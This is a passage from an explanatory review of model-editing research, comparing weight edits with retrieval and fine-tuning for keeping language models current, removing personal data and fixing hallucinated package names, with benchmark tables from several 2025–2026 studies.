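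If other researchers confirm the result, it is a problem for anyone who wants to combine editing with retrieval. A developer might edit the most important facts into a model and keep the rest in a document store, but the edits could make the model worse at using the store. Checking the edited facts and their logical consequences would not reveal this damage.

### Teaching a fact through a story

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, try to make consequences follow by changing how a model learns a fact. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's. Their procedure has four steps:

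1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short news story in which the company appoints Sterling.
2. The model that is to learn the fact recalls related things it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and turns them into questions. One might ask for the slogan of the company that Sterling leads.
3. A copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. The model trains to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

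The questions make the model use the new fact together with its old knowledge, so the training covers many consequences without anyone having to list them.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3, with 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion. They used three sets of new facts. FictBio has 38 realistic changes, such as invented people becoming heads of government. The version of MQuAKE they used has 341 false facts. ReCoE has 3,263, and its questions require skills such as counting and comparing. The table shows the percentage of the indirect questions that Qwen3 answered correctly after reasoning step by step. The last two rows show results from whichever of two training versions worked better on each set.

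| Method | FictBio | MQuAKE | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.4 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Stories with direct questions | 92.0 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Stories with multi-step questions | 94.4 | 83.0 | 78.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning can undo an ordinary edit even when the question is direct. On FictBio, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 96.5% when Qwen3 answered at once, but 17.5% when it reasoned first. Many current models reason before answering, so efficacy scores from models that answer at once may be poor predictors of how well the edits would work in them. After multi-step training, Qwen3 still answered 98.2% of these direct questions correctly when it reasoned first.

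Adding multi-step questions to the training data helped little with realistic facts. Training on stories and direct questions gave 92.0% accuracy on FictBio, and multi-step questions added 2.4 points. They helped more on 32 questions that each needed two or three new facts, raising accuracy from 84.4% to 99.0%. They also helped much more with the false facts in the other two sets. Some of those facts were so implausible that the model's reasoning labeled them fictional and the model went back to its old answer.

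When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements, scores dropped substantially on all three sets. In some of the training answers, the model treated a bare statement as something the user wanted it to assume, even though it conflicted with the truth.

The method did little harm to the rest of the model. Qwen3 answered 95.4% of unrelated FictBio questions correctly, compared with 97.0% before training, and its MMLU score did not drop. When the researchers taught the MQuAKE facts in five successive groups, the model forgot a little of the earlier groups but did not collapse. It sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

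### How many edits does a change need?

The question counts in RippleEdits allow a rough estimate of how many more edits are needed if a fact's consequences must be edited too. For each recent fact, the test has on average 2.5 questions about logical consequences, such as the new sibling's own sibling. A database would list each of these consequences as a separate fact. If each needed its own edit, one change would take 3.5 edits on average. The 500,000 changes that WikiBigEdit implies between two model releases would then take 1.75 million edits, which is still within the longest run reported.

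Another 18.6 questions per recent fact use indirect descriptions or other names. A model that can reason with its edited facts needs no extra edits for these. If the model can't, and an editor has to write in every answer, one change takes about 22 edits and the total comes to 11 million. That is a low estimate, because the test covers only 54 relations and two steps. At UltraEdit's fastest rate, 11 million edits would take nine days, so speed would still not be the obstacle. The edits might interfere with each other, though, because many consequences concern the same subject and therefore have almost the same key.

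On the other hand, some of the 500,000 changes are probably consequences of others, because Wikidata's contributors often record both a change and its consequences. If all the changes came in groups of 3.5 and each edit also updated the facts that logically follow from it, about 143,000 edits would be enough. This is a best case, since many new facts have no recorded consequences.

Gao and colleagues come closest to changing one fact with one edit, but each edit takes a lot of computation. Their training used about 25 to 55 questions per fact and took 6 to 36 minutes per fact on one graphics processor with Qwen3. At 6 minutes per fact, WikiBigEdit's 3,350 changes a day would require 14 processors running around the clock, which a large developer could easily afford. But the largest set they tried had 3,263 facts, slightly fewer than one day's changes.

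## Editing compared with retrieval and fine-tuning

Pinter and Elhadad's objection is also practical, since another method may work better even if editing works to some extent. They preferred retrieval, and the other main alternative is continual fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues compared both with editing on WikiBigEdit, their dataset of about half a million new and altered Wikidata facts.

### How the rivals take in a fact

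In the version of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that Thede and colleagues used, adding a fact leaves the language model unchanged. A program stores the fact as a question and answer, such as "What is the color of Turnberry Lighthouse?" and "white", along with a vector that a small separate model computes from the question. When a user asks a question, the program computes a vector for it and finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors. It puts these and their answers before the user's question in the prompt, and the language model then answers.

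Adding a fact to the store takes almost no time, but every question then takes longer to answer. Searching the store and reading the longer prompt roughly doubled the time the models needed. The test questions were short, however. If a user's prompt already contained a long document, two more facts would add little to the time.

Fine-tuning takes extra computation when the developer adds facts, but the updated model answers about as fast as before. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, the addition is the product of two thin matrices with 32,768 entries in total. They split the facts into eight groups by date and trained on each group for ten passes, without going back to earlier groups.

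They also tried model merging, which means averaging the weights of two versions of a model. After training on each group, they combined the new weights with the base weights, with the base weights counting for 75%. If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.4 afterwards, the merged model would have 1.1, and training on the next group would start from there. With equal averaging, the models learned more at first but forgot more later.

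### Half a million changes from Wikidata

The study used five models with seven or eight billion weights each. On Llama 2, the editors ROME, its repaired version and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits.

The table shows the other methods' results on the whole set, as percentages averaged across the five models. The persona questions ask for the same facts in the style of a pirate, a caveman or a detective in a crime novel.

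| Questions | Before updating | RAG | LoRA | LoRA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stored or trained | 45.4 | 97.1 | 52.8 | 63.3 |
| Reworded | 43.3 | 84.3 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Persona | 37.7 | 72.6 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Two-step | 40.1 | 48.6 | 36.7 | 47.4 |
| Similar facts that should not change | 45.0 | 54.1 | 37.7 | 55.7 |

In their discussion, Thede and colleagues give lower figures for RAG, 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on persona questions. These may come from later in the run, when the store was fuller. The scoring also seems generous. The unedited models score 45% here, although the same study reports that they left 82% of the questions unsolved, so partly correct answers probably earn credit. RAG's lead is large enough that stricter scoring probably wouldn't reverse it.

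LoRA without merging worked fairly well for the first 100,000 facts and then declined. On Mistral it sometimes failed completely. LoRA with merging learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 facts, and training on new facts sometimes even improved answers about earlier ones. It did much better than the editors, but 63% is only 18 points better than not updating the model at all, which is a poor result for a method meant to keep a model current.

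### Where retrieval failed

RAG hardly helped with questions that needed two facts. For example, WikiBigEdit includes the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question combining them asks who makes the thing that podcasts are named after. It never mentions the iPod, so a search for similar questions is likely to miss the second fact. Retrieval found the first fact less than half the time and both facts for only 10% of the questions. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did little better than they would have with the first one alone.

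RAG also had a form of forgetting. The program always found a stored question when a user repeated it exactly, but accuracy on reworded and persona questions about older facts fell with each large group of additions, because more of the stored questions resembled the one the user asked. Adding an entry leaves the others unchanged but can push one of them out of the top two results, so obscure facts are not completely safe in a store either.

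Retrieval also changes unrelated answers. The program always adds two facts to the prompt, relevant or not, and RAG's score on facts that should not change rose by nine points. The extra text helped here, perhaps by showing the models what form of answer the test required.

### How UltraEdit would compare

Thede and colleagues finished their study before UltraEdit appeared, and there seems to be no published test that directly compares UltraEdit with retrieval on these facts. But Ma and colleagues report UltraEdit's scores on the same kinds of question, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the gain over the unedited model in percentage points, for Mistral.

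| Questions | RAG | LoRA with merging | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored, trained or edited | 50 | 13 | 37 |
| Reworded | 39 | 10 | 32 |
| Persona | 34 | 12 | 27 |
| Two-step | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The UltraEdit scores come from a run of about 17,000 edits, while the others are averages over the full set. The setups also differ, since unedited Mistral scored 39% in one study and 49% in the other. But UltraEdit's gain on the edited questions was still 33 points after 500,000 edits, so it would probably have beaten both versions of LoRA, though not RAG. The study's conclusion that simple fine-tuning outperforms specialized editors is out of date for this kind of LoRA training. It may still be right for better fine-tuning, because the method that trains repeatedly on the whole list of facts did better than UltraEdit in strict tests.

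Editing could still take less total time than retrieval for a popular model. At its fastest, UltraEdit needs about four minutes to make one day's changes. If retrieval added a tenth of a second to each question, the delays would add up to four minutes after about 2,400 questions. A service with millions of users would pass that number almost immediately, so it would have a reason to prefer editing if the answers were equally good.

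### Letting the model reject what the search finds

He and colleagues, who want retrieval to replace editing, propose a method that doesn't always add text to the prompt. They call it selective contextual reasoning (SCR). It has three steps:

1. A search program finds the stored facts most similar to the question.
2. The language model picks the one that helps to answer the question, or replies that none of them does.
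3. If the model picked a fact, it answers with that fact in the prompt. Otherwise it answers from its own knowledge.

The second step is there because a fact can closely resemble a question without helping to answer it. For example, one of the false facts in the test was that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, which closely resembles a question about his mother's name but doesn't help to answer it.

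He and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods on 839 false facts about popular subjects and 1,301 ZsRE facts, adding one fact at a time. The models answered freely, and an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared within the first 30 tokens. The table gives four scores for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model: efficacy, generalization, specificity and ripple effects, which here include other names for the subject.

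| Method | Popular subjects | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 92.4 / 83.6 / 98.0 / 35.3 | 78.9 / 66.6 / 98.7 / 41.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 / 42.4 / 16.9 / 13.8 | 77.3 / 65.2 / 76.4 / 13.7 |
| GRACE | 95.4 / 0.1 / 98.4 / 8.0 | 97.4 / 3.7 / 100 / 7.7 |
| WISE | 1.9 / 2.4 / 88.7 / 6.4 | 13.6 / 13.2 / 91.5 / 6.2 |

SCR has the best overall balance. On ZsRE, its advantage over AlphaEdit is small for the edited questions and their rewordings, and much larger for unrelated answers and ripple effects. But SCR still got more than half of the ripple effects wrong, and it has to run the model an extra time to choose a fact. The larger set contains less than half of one day's changes in WikiBigEdit. This is a small test for a conclusion as broad as the "no more model editing" in the paper's title, especially since RAG began to have trouble with older facts as its store grew.

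### Questions about the past

A model may answer wrongly even when the facts in its store are correct. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected events from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes in who was the world's richest person. They asked models trained on earlier text about both these events and the years before 2024. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from Llama 3.1.

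| Method | Before 2024 | One recent fact | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| RAG | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

RAG was far better than editing on recent facts, but it ruined most of the answers about the past. The same happened with GPT-4o, a much larger model, whose score on older questions fell from 61% to 10%. One of these questions is who was the richest person in March 2014. The answer is Bill Gates, but the retrieval store covers only 2024 and 2025, so the prompt fills with later names and the model presumably picks one of them.

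Chronos, the researchers' own method, takes dates into account. It gives each stored fact the score

α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the time between the fact and the period in the question, τ sets how quickly a fact loses relevance with that distance, and α balances the two parts. It also asks the model what it remembers about the period and puts everything on a timeline. With GPT-4o, leaving out the model's own memories cut accuracy on older questions from 64% to 6%. A retrieval system therefore still depends on the knowledge in the weights, and its designers have to decide when that knowledge should take priority.

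### When a model does not use the text

Critics of retrieval usually worry that a model will ignore the text in its prompt and repeat what it learned in training. Whether it does seems to depend on the model and on how believable the text is. In WikiBigEdit, where the facts were real, the five models scored between 95% and 99% when the exact question was in the retrieval store, so they nearly always used the retrieved answer.

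Some models were less likely to use false facts about famous people. With SCR, Llama 3.1 gave the new answer to 92% of the questions about popular subjects, but Llama 2 did so for only 52%. Both had the same store and search program, so the difference must come from the models. Llama 2 either classified many of the facts as irrelevant or was given them and still answered from what it had learned in training.

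In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) avoided most such conflicts by inventing plausible events for 2030 to 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan. Retrieval methods that follow links between facts got only 17.1% of the questions right, and the models declined to answer 72.5% of the time. The paper says in one place that the models declined even when they had the relevant facts, and in another that the search often failed to find them, so the 72.5% does not measure how often models ignore retrieved text.

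Simpler methods that put new facts in the prompt reached 90.9% on direct questions about the events, but 32.7% on questions about likely consequences, such as an event's effect on the economy. The models in these tests were much better at repeating a supplied fact than at reasoning from it, though most were small, and larger models may reason better. Editing could worsen the problem, since Anand found that edited models were less able to tell reliable documents from unreliable ones.

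### Training on the facts and retrieving them too

A developer can both change the weights and keep an external store. Zheng and colleagues built a training method, SYNAPSE, in which GPT-4.1 writes news articles about new events, along with questions that each have a good and a bad answer. Each bad answer is an outdated claim, an invention or a needless refusal. The model first trains on the articles and then learns to prefer the good answers. Half of the data in this second stage is general training data, to protect the model's other abilities.

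After learning 542 facts this way, Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for methods that put the facts in the prompt. The trained model did better on questions about consequences but worse on exact details such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to its prompt fixed the errors with numbers, and this combination came first or second on every type of question. This suggests using training to help the model reason about an event and retrieval to supply the figures.

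This method needs a lot of data, though. The researchers generated about 28,000 question-and-answer sets to teach 542 facts, or roughly 52 per fact. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 1,536, although it had nearly levelled off by the end.

Ordinary LoRA training produced only about 12% correct answers in this study, but it reached 71% on single recent facts in *RAG or Learning?*. Fine-tuning results vary so much with the training material and the questions that one bad score is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

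### A separate memory inside the model

Some newer models have a conditional memory, which works a little like a store and holds learned vectors for many short sequences of tokens. When the text contains "Michael Jordan", the model looks up the vector for that phrase and uses it in its calculations. DeepSeek's version is called Engram, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have similar memories. When researchers switched off the Engram memory, the model did much worse on factual questions but could still mostly understand and reason about text in its prompt, so much of its factual knowledge seems to depend on the memory.

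Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, use this memory to edit facts without touching the rest of the model. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several rewordings of the statement to edit.
2. The editor finds one change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer for all the wordings, much as ROME searches for a new value.
3. It lists the memory entries that each wording uses at the end of the subject's name.
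4. It spreads the wanted change over those entries, for a whole group of facts at once.

The last step uses the formula

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

A records which entries each wording uses, B holds the desired changes, and U holds the resulting changes to the entries. Λ contains the penalty for changing each entry, which is higher for short or common phrases because they appear more often in other texts.

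Suppose one wording uses the entries for "Michael Jordan" and "player Michael Jordan", with penalties of 1 and 0.1, and the wanted change is 1. The formula changes the first entry by 0.08 and the second by 0.83, which together make up about 92% of the wanted change. Most of the change is in "player Michael Jordan", the phrase that fewer texts contain.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.5% and generalization was 97.0%. Specificity was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. MoEEdit, which changes the model's ordinary layers, matched the efficacy but reached only 67.1% for generalization and 63.5% for specificity. In a run of 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though it became noticeably worse at recognizing paraphrases.

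The researchers also switched off the changes belonging to one fact at a time. The new answer usually disappeared, whereas switching off the same number of other changes had no effect. A developer could probably withdraw a single edit this way, which is hard to do when thousands of edits share one matrix.

### Does a separate memory answer the objection?

Some editing researchers would say that methods that use an external store aren't editing. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* both class these methods as retrieval, including GRACE, which stores vectors instead of text. By that definition, the success of such a method supports Pinter and Elhadad's objection.

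EngramEdit is harder to classify. It changes weights from the model's original training, so it is editing in the strict sense. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* lists retrieval's weaknesses as dependence on search quality, limited room in the prompt, and added delay and complexity. EngramEdit avoids several of these because its lookup by phrase needs no search and takes up no room in the prompt.

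The lookup also happens again whenever the model writes a new name. If the model reasons from podcasts to the iPod, it will look up "iPod" without a separate search. This may be why EngramEdit had nearly three times the accuracy of the best rival editor on multi-step MQuAKE questions when the model reasoned step by step. Retrieval systems can also search again during reasoning. In *RAG or Learning?*, repeated searching raised Llama 3.1's score on questions about several subjects from 17% to 32% but lowered its score on single recent facts from 80% to 65%.

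The design is consistent with part of the criticism, because it separates facts from the rest of the model. But Pinter and Elhadad wanted a store of facts whose entries people could read and the model could cite as sources, and this design allows neither. Each entry also corresponds to a phrase rather than a fact, so changing the entry for "Michael Jordan" could affect any statement about him. CounterFact's specificity questions would not detect this, because they concern other people.

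The 5,000 edits amount to about a day and a half of the changes in WikiBigEdit. Cai and colleagues compared their method only with other editing methods and forms of fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether their method would do better than a simple store of questions and answers.

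## Uses that need only a limited number of edits

Some developers only want to fix one kind of error or remove one set of details, so the number of facts in the world hardly matters to them. Editing could be useful for these jobs if the changes last and no simpler method works as well.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers build software partly from packages of ready-made code, and most Python packages come from a public collection called PyPI. Language models that help with programming sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. When asked for packages to work with a European weather centre's tools, Llama 3.1 named some real ones, such as cffi and iris, and some invented ones, such as ecmwfr and pyeawr. This is a security risk because an attacker can register a harmful package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it.

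In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these errors in three models with about seven or eight billion weights each. They gave each model every task from an existing set of programming tasks five times and looked up every recommended package on PyPI. A name counted as real only if the package had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. For each model, they kept the tasks for which more than half of its answers contained an invented name, which left 741 tasks for DeepSeekCoder, 609 for Qwen3 and 1,134 for Llama 3.1. They then drew four groups of 50 tasks per model, made a separate edited version with each group, and tested these versions on the remaining tasks.

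Their method, BOUND, finds the five weight matrices that most affect whether the model favors invented names over real ones, and attaches a small LoRA addition to each. It then trains these additions to make the real names in the model's own answers more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping predictions on other prompts close to what they were. Unlike an edit to a triple, this doesn't replace one object with another. The process takes less than two minutes.

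The table shows results on tasks that played no part in the editing, as percentages averaged across the three models.

| Method | Recommended names that were invented | Answers with at least one real package |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 44.2 | 80.5 |
| BOUND | 15.3 | 82.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 27.5 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT | 41.4 | 80.6 |
| ROME | 31.5 | 22.0 |

On the 50 tasks used for editing, BOUND reduced the share of invented names further, from 44.6% to 9.0%. ROME mostly stopped the models from recommending real packages, and MEMIT changed little. Both methods are designed for edits with a clear subject and a single new object, which these tasks don't have.

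BOUND did some harm. The share of Qwen3's answers with a real package fell from 79.9% to 74.3%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share solved on the first attempt fell by about 1.4 percentage points for both DeepSeekCoder and Qwen3, but rose slightly for Llama 3.1. The benefit carried over only weakly to writing code, where the share of invented packages fell from 26.2% to 22.8%, and better to installation commands, where it fell from 33.4% to 22.0%.

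The scoring checks only that a package exists, not that it suits the task, so a model that recommended the same few famous packages every time would get a perfect score. A program could also look up each name on PyPI before the user sees it. Developers would still need this check after editing, since about 15% of the names were still invented. But the lookup would approve a harmful package that an attacker had already registered under an invented name, so it helps if the model invents fewer names.

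The edits used only fifty tasks, although there is no limit to the number of possible invented names. They worked on new tasks because they changed a general tendency instead of correcting names one by one. Some large groups of errors may therefore need far fewer edits than there are errors.

### Functions that have gone out of date

Other lists in software are short. Library developers sometimes replace a function and announce the new name, as PyTorch did when it replaced torch.svd() with torch.linalg.svd(). Models trained on older code continue to suggest the old function. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten editing methods on more than 70 such functions, using three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights.

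AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that makes larger changes to the more important layers, was best at getting the models to use the new functions, even in code unlike the examples used for editing, but it also changed unrelated suggestions. When the researchers confined each edit to layers that mattered mainly for the relevant function, specificity improved by 45.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model.

A list outside the model can also correct these names. A program scans the code the model writes for an outdated function, inserts the new name and lets the model continue from there. According to Lin and colleagues, their edited models were better at supplying the inputs that the new function needs, and users didn't have to wait for the scan. They consider the outside list more suitable when the correct name matters more than the inputs or the delay.

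### Removing personal data

The case for editing is stronger when the aim is to remove information from a model, which retrieval can't do. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes real email addresses and phone numbers. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-J with the passages that precede such details in the Pile. Given passages of 200 tokens, it reproduced 537 email addresses, 161 phone numbers and 168 web addresses.

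Their editor makes the model write a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" instead. It uses nearly the same formula as MEMIT but changes every layer, in proportion to how much that layer contributed to the original answer. The researchers edited all the leaked details together and then tested the model with passages of three lengths. Total leaks fell from 2,655 to 5, although the paper's separate counts before editing add up to 2,179. Prompts that gave only a person's name caused 114 leaks before the edits and none afterwards. Scores on general tests hardly changed. MEMIT left 20 leaks from the passages and altered the model's ordinary writing more.

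GRACE did well only when the test used the same passages as the edits. On those 200-token passages, it cut GPT-J's email leaks from 537 to 7, but on 50-token passages, 313 of the original 353 leaks remained. A developer who tested only the edited prompts would have missed these remaining leaks.

Compiling the list of what to remove can also be difficult. Ruzzetti and colleagues could search the Pile because it is public, but few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that removal methods require a precise list and don't reveal which personal data a model has memorized. This kind of editing also can't remove secrets that, unlike email addresses, have no fixed format.

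### Whether the data is really gone

A model that no longer leaks a fact in ordinary use may still contain it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), researchers recovered "deleted" facts 38% of the time from models edited with methods such as ROME. A recovery counted if the right answer was among a set number of guesses. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), Baser, Yeo and colleagues report that about 80% of edited facts were still recoverable across three models and five older and newer editing methods. Many of their facts, which came from CounterFact, are easier to guess than a phone number, so the rate for personal data could be lower.

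Publishing the edited weights adds another risk. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that someone who has the weights from before and after an edit can often work out what the developer changed.

Other ways of removing data have weaknesses too. According to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), even exact unlearning, which many researchers consider the gold standard, can leave removed data exposed. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that some editing methods compare well with specialized methods at removing knowledge from a model's original training, although ROME and MEMIT sometimes left the model unusable. Editing can make accidental leaks much rarer, but a company that has promised to delete someone's data shouldn't rely on it alone.

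Correcting a harmful error urgently is an easier task. If a model gives a dangerous dose for a drug, the fix only has to stop users from seeing that dose until the developer can do something more thorough, even if an expert could still recover the old answer. The edit might take seconds, but checking that it holds for different wordings and hasn't changed the doses the model gives for other drugs would take longer. These studies don't test an urgent fix like this in a deployed model.

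### Edits as experiments

Pinter and Elhadad accept model editing as a way to study how models work. For this purpose, a researcher can change a fact, observe how the model's behaviour changes, and discard the edited copy. The edit doesn't have to last or be useful to anyone.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used edits in this way to test whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite an old fact or only suppress it. One example edit changes the element Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. Using 3,000 edits, they searched for a single set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would bring back the old answers. If every edit depended on different weights, no such set should work for facts not used in the search.

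On GPT-2 XL, zeroing a set of weights covering 10% of the matrix made the old answer more likely than the new one for 82% of ROME edits not used to find the set. Across three models and both editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Zeroing the same weights before editing reduced the success rate of the edits from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on those weights.

GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5%, but after ROME edits it gave the new answers 87%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit sends such a strong signal to later layers that they don't use the original fact, which is still in the model. This could help explain why an edit so often fails to change other answers that depend on the edited fact, and why deleted facts can come back.

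A few well-chosen edits can be enough to test a simple idea about a model, and damage doesn't accumulate even over thousands of edits if each is made to a fresh copy. But a single edit can disturb more than the fact under study. Single ROME edits, each made to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, raised its average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, so researchers have to separate the effects of changing a fact from the effects of damaging the model.

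### How deployed assistants get current facts

There is no known published example of a developer correcting facts in a deployed assistant by editing its weights. A thorough search of company documents might find one, and a company could make such edits without announcing them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes other methods.

A system prompt is text that a model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use it to give Claude up-to-date information, such as details of the company's current models, and that Anthropic updates it periodically. These updates don't apply to models accessed through Anthropic's programming interface.

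Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a notice from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5's training data ended before this happened, so the notice supplies the facts and includes an instruction to check for newer information when Claude can search. A short notice is a simple way to make an urgent correction, and the developer can easily withdraw it. A prompt wouldn't work for half a million facts, because the model has to process all of it in every conversation.

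Web search can cover many more facts. In a 2026 post about elections, Anthropic says that Claude doesn't automatically have information about recent candidates or results but can find it when search is on. Search helps only if the model uses it, so the company tested whether more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three variations, triggered a search.

Developers also release new models. Anthropic's *System Prompts* has an entry for Claude Opus 4.7 dated 16 April 2026. Claude Opus 5 was in use by early August, and Anthropic's *Release notes* record the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. A new version number doesn't show whether a company trained the model from scratch or continued training an older one.

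### When a new model replaces the old one

Edits don't carry over to a model trained from scratch, because the editor calculated them for the old model's weights. If the developer fine-tunes the edited model instead, some edits survive. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on other tasks, such as commonsense questions. The table shows efficacy after 1,000 ZsRE edits, as a percentage.

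| Edited model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| Llama 2 with AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

A developer would therefore have to test the edits after each round of fine-tuning and redo any that failed. This is especially important for personal data, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test how often fine-tuning brings deleted details back.

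When a new model replaces the edited one, a developer can reuse the list of corrections, leaving out any facts that the new model already gets right. Redoing the edits would be quick, but testing them could take more work because a method that succeeds on one model may fail on the next.

Before training the new model, the developer can also add the corrections to its training data and remove personal data from it. Adding a correction doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it, particularly if the falsehood it corrects appears much more often in the data. The developer can then use the list as test questions for the new model.

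Replacing models frequently makes editing easier but less valuable. A model used for two months would need about 200,000 edits to keep up with WikiBigEdit, compared with 500,000 over five months, so fewer edits could interfere with each other. But each correction would also become unnecessary sooner, when a model with newer training data replaced the edited one. Editing is more useful to organizations that keep the same model for years because they can't afford to retrain it or must get each new version approved.
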